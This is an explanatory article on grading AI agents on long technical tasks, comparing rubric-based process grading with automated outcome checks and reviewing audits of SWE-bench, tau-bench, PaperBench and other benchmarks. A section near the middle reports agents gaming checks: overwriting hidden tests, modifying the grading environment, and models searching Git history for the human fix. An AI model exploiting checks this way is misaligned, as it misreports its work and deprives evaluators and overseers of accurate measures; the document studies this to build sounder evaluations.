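# Process rubrics and outcome checks for evaluating AI agents on multi-step technical tasks

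## What can be graded when an agent does a long task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through many actions, such as running code, reading files or using a browser. Researchers and companies now give agents technical work that would take a person hours or days, for instance analysing a dataset, repairing a large program or reproducing a published study. Evaluators test an agent on such work by having it attempt a set of tasks and grading each attempt. They can grade the result alone, usually with an automatic check, or the work that led to it, usually against a written list of criteria. The two methods can give the same attempt conflicting grades, and their costs differ a good deal.

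A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. The *trajectory* is the full record of a run: the actions, tool outputs, intermediate files and messages. Many authors call a run a *trial* and a trajectory a *transcript* or *trace*. An *outcome check* tests only the final result, for example with a test suite, a comparison with a known answer or a measured score. *Process grading* uses the trajectory or the intermediate files to score how the agent did the work, regardless of the final result.

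Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines the outcome as the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say in its last message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), whose tasks come from business software, grading only the reply overstated the success of four systems by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points, compared with grading the reply, trajectory and final state together.

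A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which a grader scores a run, and a *criterion* is one item that the grader can decide separately. The idea comes from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, recount. They distinguish rubrics by how finely they cut. A coarse one asks for a mark on a broad quality such as rigour. The finest ones, which they call atomic, consist of yes-or-no statements, so that the grader decides whether something holds and never how much. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the usual way to turn such decisions into one number:

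$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 if not. The denominator includes only positive weights because some rubrics also use negative weights as penalties. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a run that satisfies the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10.

Adding up the criteria scores treats the criteria as independent, but in long tasks they often are not. One wrong figure early in a valuation can make the agent fail many later criteria. For this reason, *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial analysis, warns against counting each failed check as a separate mistake.

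### A running example

The following task is invented. A laboratory treats some cell samples with a drug, leaves others untreated, and measures the activity of 20,000 genes in every sample. An agent gets the measurements and must name the gene that changed most and the direction of the change, up or down. A sound analysis has six subtasks, a *subtask* being a part of the task with its own checkable result:

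1. Load the data and match each sample to its label, treated or untreated.
2. Remove bad samples, for example one that the laboratory contaminated.
3. Put the samples on a common scale, since the instrument picks up more material from some than from others.
4. Test each gene for a difference between the two groups.
5. Correct for running thousands of tests.
6. Report the gene and the direction.

The fifth subtask corrects for genes flagged by chance. If the drug did nothing, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 1,000 of the 20,000 genes. The correction makes the threshold stricter, which removes most of these false positives.

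Run A skips the second and fifth subtasks and still names the right gene and the right direction. The standard corrections do not reorder the genes, so skipping the correction cannot change which gene ranks first, but it leaves the agent without grounds for saying that the gene changed at all. The bad sample could have caused a different gene to rank first, but happened not to in this run.

In Run B, the agent does the whole analysis soundly. Its results table has the right gene at the top and shows that it was more active in the treated samples. But the agent then writes in its report that the drug lowered the gene's activity.

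An outcome check that compares the reported gene and direction with the known answer passes Run A and fails Run B. A grader who checks each subtask finds two faults in A and one in B. Someone about to act on a single report would rather have the one from Run A, but someone choosing an agent for the next hundred datasets might well prefer the agent from Run B, provided that the reversal was a one-off mistake.

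### What the grader looks at, and who the grader is

People often conflate what the grader looks at with who or what does the grading. The grader can look at the final result, the intermediate files, the agent's actions, or the decisions behind those actions. The grader itself can be code, a person, or a *model judge*, which is a language model (or an agent built on one) that applies a rubric in place of a person. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) organises its survey around a similar split between what to evaluate and how. A rubric is not the opposite of an outcome check, as the gene task shows, though the terms have come to sound like opposites because outcome checks are so often code and process grading so often uses a rubric. The right-hand column lists criteria that a rubric might contain.

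| The grader looks at | Code | A person or model judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Compare the gene and direction with the known answer | "The report names the right gene and states how large the change is" |
| Intermediate files | Confirm that the cleaned data no longer contain the bad samples | "The plot of the samples justifies the removals" |
| Actions | Search the log for a call to a correction function | "The agent looked at sample quality before it tested any gene" |
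| Decisions | Confirm that the cut-off for a bad sample lies in an allowed range | "The agent's reason for choosing this test fits the data" |

Existing benchmarks cover most of this grid. *sudo L7* (2026), a set of 60 software tasks written by senior engineers, uses a rubric to grade the final result, not the process. The tasks are open-ended, and a hidden test suite would hold every valid solution to the same tests. Each task therefore has a list of statements about the outcome, and the grader judges each one separately. The benchmark has 1,287 statements in total, with a median of 22 per task.

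Code can grade a process too. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk whose written procedure requires the agent to confirm that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. The refund tool works without the confirmation, so an agent that skips this step can refund the correct amount and send the customer the same reply as an agent that followed the procedure. A program that checks the sequence of tool calls against eight rules catches the omission. Mohammadi planted six types of fault in otherwise correct runs. The program caught every instance of four types and none of the other two, for which it had no rules. Code that grades a process tends to catch faults reliably, but only those its rules cover.

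*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses code to grade both the answer and the trajectory. In one kind of question, the agent must say whether a company ever wrote a review of some incident. The correct answer is "no", which an agent could guess. By default, the answer counts for only 30% of the marks, and the other 70% depend on the trajectory, mainly on whether the agent searched the places where such a review would have been.

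Graders can score intermediate files, which fall between the final result and the process. In *DeliverBench* (2026), the agent hands in work after each subtask of a longer project, and the benchmark keeps every version. Graders score each version based on what the agent could have known at that point, and score the final package separately. An early mistake that the agent later repairs therefore lowers the process score but may not affect the final score.

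Some rubrics mix the two kinds of evidence. The 21 tasks of DeepFinance have 84 criteria each on average, and Hahn and colleagues label every criterion as output (whether the calculations and conclusions are correct), workflow (whether the agent found and used the relevant evidence) or judgment (whether the evidence supports the agent's assumptions and decisions). Their headline score is the percentage of all criteria that a run satisfies, so it combines outcome and process in proportions that depend on how many criteria of each label the experts wrote. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) scores the two separately, with one rubric for the files the agent leaves behind and another for its trajectory. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which places agents in simulated laboratories, often gives a single finding two items, one for stating the correct conclusion and one for reaching it from evidence the agent obtained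 in that run, so a lucky guess earns only the first.

### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers first compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers as ways to train language models to solve math problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison, using grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in two ways. In the outcome-based version, the model produced 96 solutions to each training problem and learned from those that ended in the right number, whatever their steps. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

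The two versions had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% for the outcome-based version and 22.3% for the process-based one. People then read solutions with correct final answers and looked for wrong steps. They found at least one in 19.8% of the outcome-based version's solutions and 11.4% of the process-based version's. One problem was to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly got six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. Run A in the gene example is similar to this solution.

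A large advantage of the outcome-based version was that it needed a label of only one to four tokens (word fragments) per problem, while the written solutions ran to hundreds. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback suits cases with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback suits most others.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) took up the question at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labelling. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and trained separate *reward models* to pick the best solution out of many. They trained one on whether final answers were right and another on about 800,000 human labels, which marked individual steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Labelling mostly stopped at a solution's first wrong step. They compared the reward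 models by checking whether the solution each ranked highest had the correct final answer, so an outcome check still decided which kind of feedback was better.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Lightman and colleagues had two reward models each choose from 1,860 solutions per problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the model trained on outcomes did so for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. These figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the step-labelled training set was about ten times smaller and the researchers had deliberately filled it with convincing wrong solutions. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of reward model trained on identical solutions, labelled by the large step-trained model instead of by people. Feedback on steps again produced better results, at every amount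 of data they tried.

The amount of step feedback probably explains the apparent conflict with the earlier result. Uesato and colleagues trained their step-based reward model on only 1,560 labelled solutions, and the trend in the later experiment suggests that a little step feedback helps about as much as a lot of outcome feedback.

It is unclear how much of this applies to agents. Both studies examined training feedback for short written solutions, in which each line either follows from the earlier lines or does not. An agent's action, such as opening a file or dropping a sample, is rarely right or wrong in that sense. Lightman and colleagues said it was unknown how far their results apply beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to diverge more in other fields, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, while bad conduct elsewhere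 can improve the measured result.

Later research has partly reduced the cost of step labels by computing them from outcomes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one method, Math-Shepherd, which rates a step by how often solutions continued from that step end correctly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, and that researchers have had to estimate it from eventual outcomes as well. Labels computed this way reward whatever tends to lead to success. They would do little to penalize an agent that skips the correction for running thousands of tests, since skipping it never changes the top gene.

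### How far two graders agree

Process grading by people also depends on the graders finding the same errors. The 19.8% above is an average over raters. The figure was 7.9% when both raters had to find an error for it to count, and 31.7% when one rater was enough. Any study that uses people or model judges has to show how well its graders agree, and the plain percentage of agreement can overstate how well they do.

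Suppose two graders decide one criterion, "the agent removed the bad samples", for ten runs. Both say yes to seven runs and both say no to one. On the remaining two they split, each saying yes to one that the other rejects. They agree on 8 of 10, or 80%. But each grader said yes to eight runs out of ten, and two people who said yes that often without looking would agree often too: on a yes in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and on a no in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68%. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, removes this share:

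$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when graders agree less often than chance. If each grader had said yes to only five of the ten runs, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappa therefore depends on how common a "yes" is as well as on how careful the graders are, so a criterion that nearly every run satisfies can have a low kappa even when the graders rarely disagree.

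## How automated outcome checks work and where they go wrong

An automated outcome check is a program that grades the final result of a run. The task author writes it once, and it grades every agent's runs on that task. The kind of result determines what the author has to supply.

### The main kinds of check

Software benchmarks usually run a test suite on the agent's code change. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from public Python projects on GitHub, where someone reported a problem (an *issue*) and a developer submitted a change that fixed it (a *pull request*). The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. The evaluator then applies the agent's change and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass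 on a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The run passes only if every test in both sets passes.

Such a task needs a copy of the project that runs the same way every time, a reference solution that passes the tests, and tests that accept every correct change. The tests are the hard part, because developers normally write them for one particular fix.

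Some benchmarks use a program to generate test inputs, a method called fuzz testing. KernelBench, in which agents write fast code for graphics processors, runs the agent's code and a reference version on random arrays and compares the outputs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that KernelBench's generator changed only the numbers in the arrays, never the arrays' shape or memory layout. They estimated that this inflated the measured share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

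If the agent's job is to change a system, the check can compare the system's final state with the state a correct run would leave. τ-bench does this with the database of a simulated airline or shop whose customers the agent serves. The task writer has to list every acceptable end state, and the comparison has to include records the agent should leave alone, or it will miss unintended changes. The check should also fail an agent that does nothing, but in τ-bench such an agent often passed. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state is the initial one. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent sending only empty replies passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

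Other tasks end in an answer that a program can match against a known one. The task author needs a correct answer, a stated format and a question whose answer is hard to guess. The answer to the gene task is hard to guess because 20,000 genes and two directions give 40,000 possible answers. If the task required only the direction, a random guess would pass half the time.

Matching gets harder when an answer can be written in many correct forms. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from the benchmark PHYBench about the tension in a rope. A model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the grading program gave it zero, even though this equals the key's answer of $\sqrt{6}P/18$. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, avoided this by turning formulas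 into numbers. One contributor asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical particle, turn into light inside a solid. The team added values for the axion's speed, the refractive index and other quantities, so that the answer became a pair of numbers.

Some tasks, such as training a model to make scientific predictions, have better and worse answers rather than a single right one. The check for such a task computes a continuous metric, such as prediction error, against true values the agent has never seen. This requires data the agent can't access and a metric that improves only when the work does. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent computes every score with the benchmark's own evaluation code rather than code from the agent under test, and another agent inspects each trajectory for attempts to game the metric.

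A badly chosen metric can undo all of this. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) examined a check from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, for a task much like the gene example. The check computes precision over only the genes that truly changed, so an agent that skipped the correction for thousands of tests and reported a thousand false positives would lose no marks for them.

With any of these checks, almost all the work comes before the first run. One of the physicists behind TheoPhysEval needed about a day to work out a single reference answer, but a program can then compare any number of agents' answers with it with almost no extra work. Test suites take longer to run than a comparison of two numbers, but *Research Update*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, says they are popular for the same reason. They are quick and reusable, and nobody has to read anything.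 Because grading takes so little work, evaluators can also repeat runs. OpenAI could look at 64 runs per task when it searched for faults in SWE-bench.

### How two kinds of error distort a pass rate

A *false pass* is a bad run that the check accepts, and a *false fail* is a good run that it rejects. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of bad runs that pass and $b$ the share of good runs that fail. Then

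$$\text{observed pass rate} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Suppose a check passes 10% of bad runs ($a = 0.10$) and fails 5% of good runs ($b = 0.05$), and an agent makes 1,000 runs with a true success rate of 0.40. Of its 400 good runs, 380 pass. Of its 600 bad runs, 60 pass. The observed success rate is 0.44, close to the true rate, but about 14% of the passes are false.

On a harder benchmark, the same agent might succeed only 5% of the time. With the same error rates, the check would then pass an average of 47.5 good runs and 95 bad ones out of 1,000. The observed success rate would be 14.25%, nearly three times the true rate, and two thirds of the passes would be false. For an agent that almost always succeeds, most recorded failures are successful runs that the check wrongly failed.

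| True success rate | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are false | Share of fails that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1425 | 67% | 0.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.98 | 0.933 | 0.2% | 73% |

At a true rate of two thirds, the errors cancel, so the observed rate is correct even though the check gets one run in fifteen wrong. A correct average is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct. The errors also make differences between agents look smaller. The formula rearranges to $a + (1-a-b)p$, so two agents that truly differ by 10 points appear 8.5 points apart. Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can solve the formula for $p$, and reviewing a sample of runs is one way to estimate $a$ and $b$.

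The formula simplifies by treating $a$ and $b$ as constants. Faults cluster in particular tasks, so the check for one task may reject nearly every correct solution while the check for another rejects none. The value of $a$ also depends on both the check and the agent, because some agents more often make the mistakes that a check misses.

### Good runs that fail

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task. According to Zhang and colleagues, the engineers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject a valid solution. OpenAI published 500 of the reviewed tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

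By February 2026 progress on the 500 tasks had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the agents or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct change need not share, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention.

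In one of these tasks, the agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct change that calls the function anything else fails with an import error. In another task, the human developer's change fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

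The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 kept failing, where faults are most likely. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. An agent that couldn't guess the unstated requirements would score at most about 84%.

OpenAI probed three models from different companies and found that each could reproduce the human fix or details of the task text for some tasks, presumably because both had been in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled which version of the web framework Django had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not. Bad tests and leaked solutions made high scores hard to interpret, so OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

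OpenAI withdrew that recommendation a few months later, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each of those. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200. The best pass rate had meanwhile reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, the leading agent must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. This is partly because some of them had tests that let incomplete work through, which was the fault the engineers cited most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

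A few tests require the wrong behaviour. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from the flipt project, whose developers had implemented the operator "is not one of" as a copy of "is one of". They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark took its tests from the earlier version, so a correct implementation of the operator fails.

Physics benchmarks have similar problems. Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit six of them. On the three that draw on public exercises and exams, the auditors blamed the question, the answer key or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in four. After correction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. Those scores are only loosely comparable, because the first covers 202 questions and the second only the 116 that the researchers kept. The model's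 rise from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, which tests condensed matter theory, is more informative because the researchers kept 49 of the 50 questions, 29 of them after repair, and used the same grader both times.

TheoPhysEval's answer key contained errors even though experts on the problems wrote it and the check only compared numbers. Chandra and colleagues first thought that the best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had made errors on several problems. When they consulted the contributors, however, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers were right on all of these problems, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers also discovered after the runs that two questions didn't specify a convention, so the key now accepts each convention that the agents used.

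Finding correct results that a check has failed is slow. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) found some by having each contributor write a report on three failed or successful runs of the best agent, which a second reader checked against the trajectory. The paper also names one cause of these errors, which is that people who build hard benchmarks want low pass rates, and a contributor can get one by writing a check that even an expert's solution would fail.

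Most of this evidence comes from reviewing failed runs. False fails can only be found there, but this focus means the corrections mostly raise scores, because reviewers have no reason to check a wrong answer that happens to match a wrong key.

### Bad runs that pass

To find false passes, Zhang and colleagues tested the checks on work with known faults. They took the reference actions for 146 tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and made near-misses by deleting one step or slightly changing one value. The check rejected every near-miss on 89 tasks, but on another 33 it rejected only 53% of them on average. On the remaining 24 tasks, the correct run changes nothing in the database, and an agent that does nothing gets a full score on 23 of them.

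In Agents' Last Exam, running counterexamples confirmed faults in 27 of 82 checks. Of 158 suspected faults that survived a second review, 91 made a check too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One lenient check, for a data-processing task, compares five totals but not which customer each transaction belongs to, so assigning every transaction to "unknown customer" earns full marks. Another passes a survival analysis in which random numbers have replaced the survival times.

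These experiments prove that the checks can miss errors. Planted errors can't show how often agents make errors that the checks miss, because $a$ in the formula depends on the mistakes agents actually make. METR has twice studied how often this happens by having people read agents' code.

In August 2025, METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. About 38% (±19 points) of its attempts passed the tests that the original developers had written. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that a maintainer could not *merge* any of them (accept them into the project) without substantial further work, including the four that had passed the tests. Those four would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair each on average, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch.

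How many of the four passes were false depends on what counts as success. Only one had a fault in its core function, which is what the tests were meant to catch. But if success means a usable change, all four were false passes, because they all lacked adequate tests of their own and three also had formatting problems. Four cases are too few to put much weight on either rate, and METR's staff were estimating what the maintainers would say.

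In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models on 95 issues, along with 47 human changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes. METR treated this as the method's noise level and divided every model's approval rate by 0.68.

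After that adjustment, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was still 24 points below the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for style and others because they did not fix the issue or broke other code. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human developers, got one attempt with no feedback, and that better instructions might remove many of the complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may well have changed since.

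The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change on only one issue. Two differences help explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark. OpenAI checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct change, while METR checked whether they had done so. Even bad tests give the right verdict when they reject a wrong change. OpenAI also chose to audit the tasks most likely to have bad tests.

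### Agents that exploit the check

An agent can also pass without doing the task. It might find the answer somewhere, alter the tests, or write code that recognises the test cases and returns what they expect. SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could access. Zhu and colleagues noticed that anyone could list the archive's files and overwrite them without the password, so an agent could have replaced every test with one that always passes and scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

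Researchers built those two exploits as demonstrations, but there is also evidence from ordinary runs. A software project's Git history records every change, so if the evaluator leaves later changes in the agent's copy, the agent can find the human fix there. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a conference talk on how often models looked for it, based partly on SWE-Bench Pro runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 25% of the runs examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%. Google's Gemini models averaged about 1%, and there were no cases for OpenAI's GPT models. These figures include failed attempts, and the talk did not give the exact number of runs behind each percentage.

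It is debatable whether to call this cheating, since a working developer who looked up an existing fix would be doing the job well. Either way, exploits raise the false-pass rate for some agents but not others, so they can change the agents' ranking as well as their scores. In METR's first study, the agent also found the human solution on GitHub several times, and METR dropped those runs.

This kind of hole is fairly easy to close. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it gives the agent no network access and deletes all Git history after the date of the issue.

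### What repair has achieved

People who favour outcome checks can reply that most of these faults are ordinary bugs that better tests fix, and a good deal of evidence supports them. In CVE-Bench, where agents attack vulnerable websites, one check treated the command `SLEEP` in the database log as proof of a particular attack, so agents could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw had inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points, and correcting it required redesigning only that check.

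The largest repair so far is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by Scale AI and Reflection AI. The companies repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks. Whenever a task's description was rewritten, a second engineer had to solve the task from the text alone. The evaluator now also re-grades each change in a clean copy of the environment, where nothing else the agent did can affect the result. The 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours on this work, or about 50 minutes for each task repaired or retired. This work is done only once, and grading afterward takes no more effort than before.

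The best agents pass up to 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so few of these tasks can still be rejecting correct work. The score is not evidence of how common false passes are, because they would raise it too.

The company Datacurve instead built a new benchmark, DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes it as 113 newly written tasks with hand-written checks that test how the software behaves and leave its internal design open. Datacurve had reason to start over, because its own audit found wrong verdicts on roughly a third of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed, as VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported. Datacurve has an interest in finding fault with a competing benchmark, but OpenAI's review supports a similar conclusion.

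Zhang and colleagues called DeepSWE's checks the strongest they examined, but on 36 of 106 tasks those checks gave full marks to at least one version of the human solution with a section removed. Writing a check that accepts every correct design may make it harder to reject incomplete solutions. Zhang and colleagues also had a model write checks, and these often rejected correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, their system's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

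Repairing a check works, but one round has rarely been enough, and repair can only improve how the check covers things its author knows how to test. It does not help when the agent reaches a correct result through poor work. It also would not have caught everything METR's reviewers complained about. Three of the four changes that passed the tests in the 2025 study had missing or substandard documentation, and it is hard to write a test for whether an explanation is good.

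## Splitting a task into scored subtasks

Agents of quite different ability can have almost the same pass rate on a long task. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.95, and one failed step fails the task. The agent completes $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of such tasks. At 0.90 per step it completes 12%. An agent at 0.80 completes 1.2% and an agent at 0.70 completes 0.08%, so a benchmark of 100 tasks could hardly distinguish them. But if both continue after a failed step, the better agent averages 16 correct steps per task and the worse one averages 14.

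Real steps are not independent, partly because failures cluster in hard tasks. Suppose an agent attempts a set of 20-step tasks, and its steps never fail in half of them but succeed 90% of the time in the other half. The average step still succeeds 95% of the time, but the agent completes 56% of the tasks, instead of the 36% it would complete if every step had a 95% success rate. Agents also notice and repair their own mistakes. Repairing half of its errors would raise an agent's effective success rate from 95% to 97.5% per step, and it would complete 60% of the tasks.

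*DeliverBench* describes a repair of this kind in a simulated investigation of a company's payments. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, scored zero on the second of 14 subtasks because it had not handed in a required workbook of transactions. During the third subtask it noticed that the file was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows. Its final package scored 84.1 out of 100, the highest of the seven agents tested, whereas multiplying step rates would have counted the project as a failure at the second subtask.

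Pass rates on hard benchmarks bunch together. In *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents tried to reproduce experiments from 93 scientific papers, and four of them fully reproduced exactly seven papers each. *Partial credit* gives a run that completes only some subtasks or criteria a score between zero and full marks. With partial credit, the same four agents averaged 52.5%, 49.2%, 45.5% and 40.8%. Whether such differences mean anything depends on how the evaluator divides the task and adds up the scores for its parts.

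### Checkpoints, milestones and trees

The simplest division is a series of checkpoints, scored by how far the agent gets before its first failure. This suits tasks in which each step depends on the one before, as when an intruder must find a password before logging in. In the 20-step example, an agent with a 0.80 chance of passing each step gets through an average of 4.0 steps before failing, and an agent with a 0.70 chance gets through 2.3. The disadvantage is that good work after the first failure earns no credit. If the six subtasks of the gene example have weights of 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, Run A, which never removed the bad samples, fails at the second subtask and scores 1 out of 10.

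Unordered milestones earn credit wherever they occur in a run. Run A now gets 6 out of 10, with marks for loading the data, putting the samples on a common scale, testing the genes and reporting the right answer. Run B, which did everything soundly but then reported the wrong direction, gets 9 and so ranks above Run A, the reverse of their order under the outcome check.

Two benchmarks from 2024 used partial credit of this sort for agents. AgentBoard, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, computes a progress rate after every action. For tasks with $K$ subgoals, the rate after action $t$ is

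$$r_t = \max_{i \le t}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

where $s_i$ is the state of the environment after action $i$, and $f(s_i, g_k)$ is 1 if that state satisfies subgoal $g_k$ and 0 if not. Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent that reaches four of five subgoals and then undoes its work still scores 0.8.

TheAgentCompany, by Xu, Song and colleagues, simulates a software company and attaches points to checkpoints within each task. Its partial score is

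$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent earns every point and 0 otherwise. An unfinished run therefore always scores below one half. With the points of the gene example, Run A would get 0.30 and Run B 0.45. The formula keeps some of the severity of a pass or fail while still separating agents that rarely finish.

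A *rubric tree* divides the task into branches, and the branches into smaller branches, until it reaches *leaves* that a grader can decide. The grader scores only the leaves. Every other node gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it, its children:

$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c s_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Repeating this up to the root gives the score for the whole run. Suppose the gene task has three branches: data preparation (the first three subtasks), statistics (the fourth and fifth) and the report (the sixth). The leaves keep their earlier weights.

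| Node | Weights of its leaves | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 1, 2, 2 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Statistics | 2, 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Report | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Root, if the branches have weights 5, 4 and 1 | | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Root, if the branches have equal weights | | 0.70 | 0.67 |

With branch weights of 5, 4 and 1, the tree gives the same scores as the flat list. With equal branch weights, Run A ranks first because the single leaf under "report" now counts for a third of the total instead of a tenth. A leaf's share of the total is its share among its siblings multiplied by the share of each branch above it. This is easy to overlook when writing a large tree one branch at a time.

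### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubric trees to grade agents on replicating machine-learning research. OpenAI's benchmark has 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors. It may not use their code and must write all of its own, including a script that regenerates the paper's results. After the run, the evaluator copies the agent's files to a fresh machine and runs the script there, so a grader can distinguish regenerated results from numbers the agent simply wrote into a file.

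Two engineers drafted each tree, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and each tree took several weeks. They kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could decide each leaf in under 15 minutes. They also required that satisfying all of a node's children satisfy the node, so that the leaves left out nothing important. Weights reflect how much a node matters to the paper compared with its siblings, which may have little to do with its difficulty.

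The trees have 8,316 leaves of three types. Graders use code development leaves to check whether the source code appears to implement something correctly, execution leaves to check whether the script ran it, and result match leaves to check whether the regenerated results agree with a finding of the paper. Result match leaves would be enough in principle, since replication means matching the results, but most agents would score zero if graded on them alone. Graders usually can't tell whether code works by reading it, so code development leaves wouldn't be enough on their own.

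| | Leaves | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1, kept working for the full time | People, best of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 3,674 | 35.4% | 43.3% | 72.4% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Result match | 566 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
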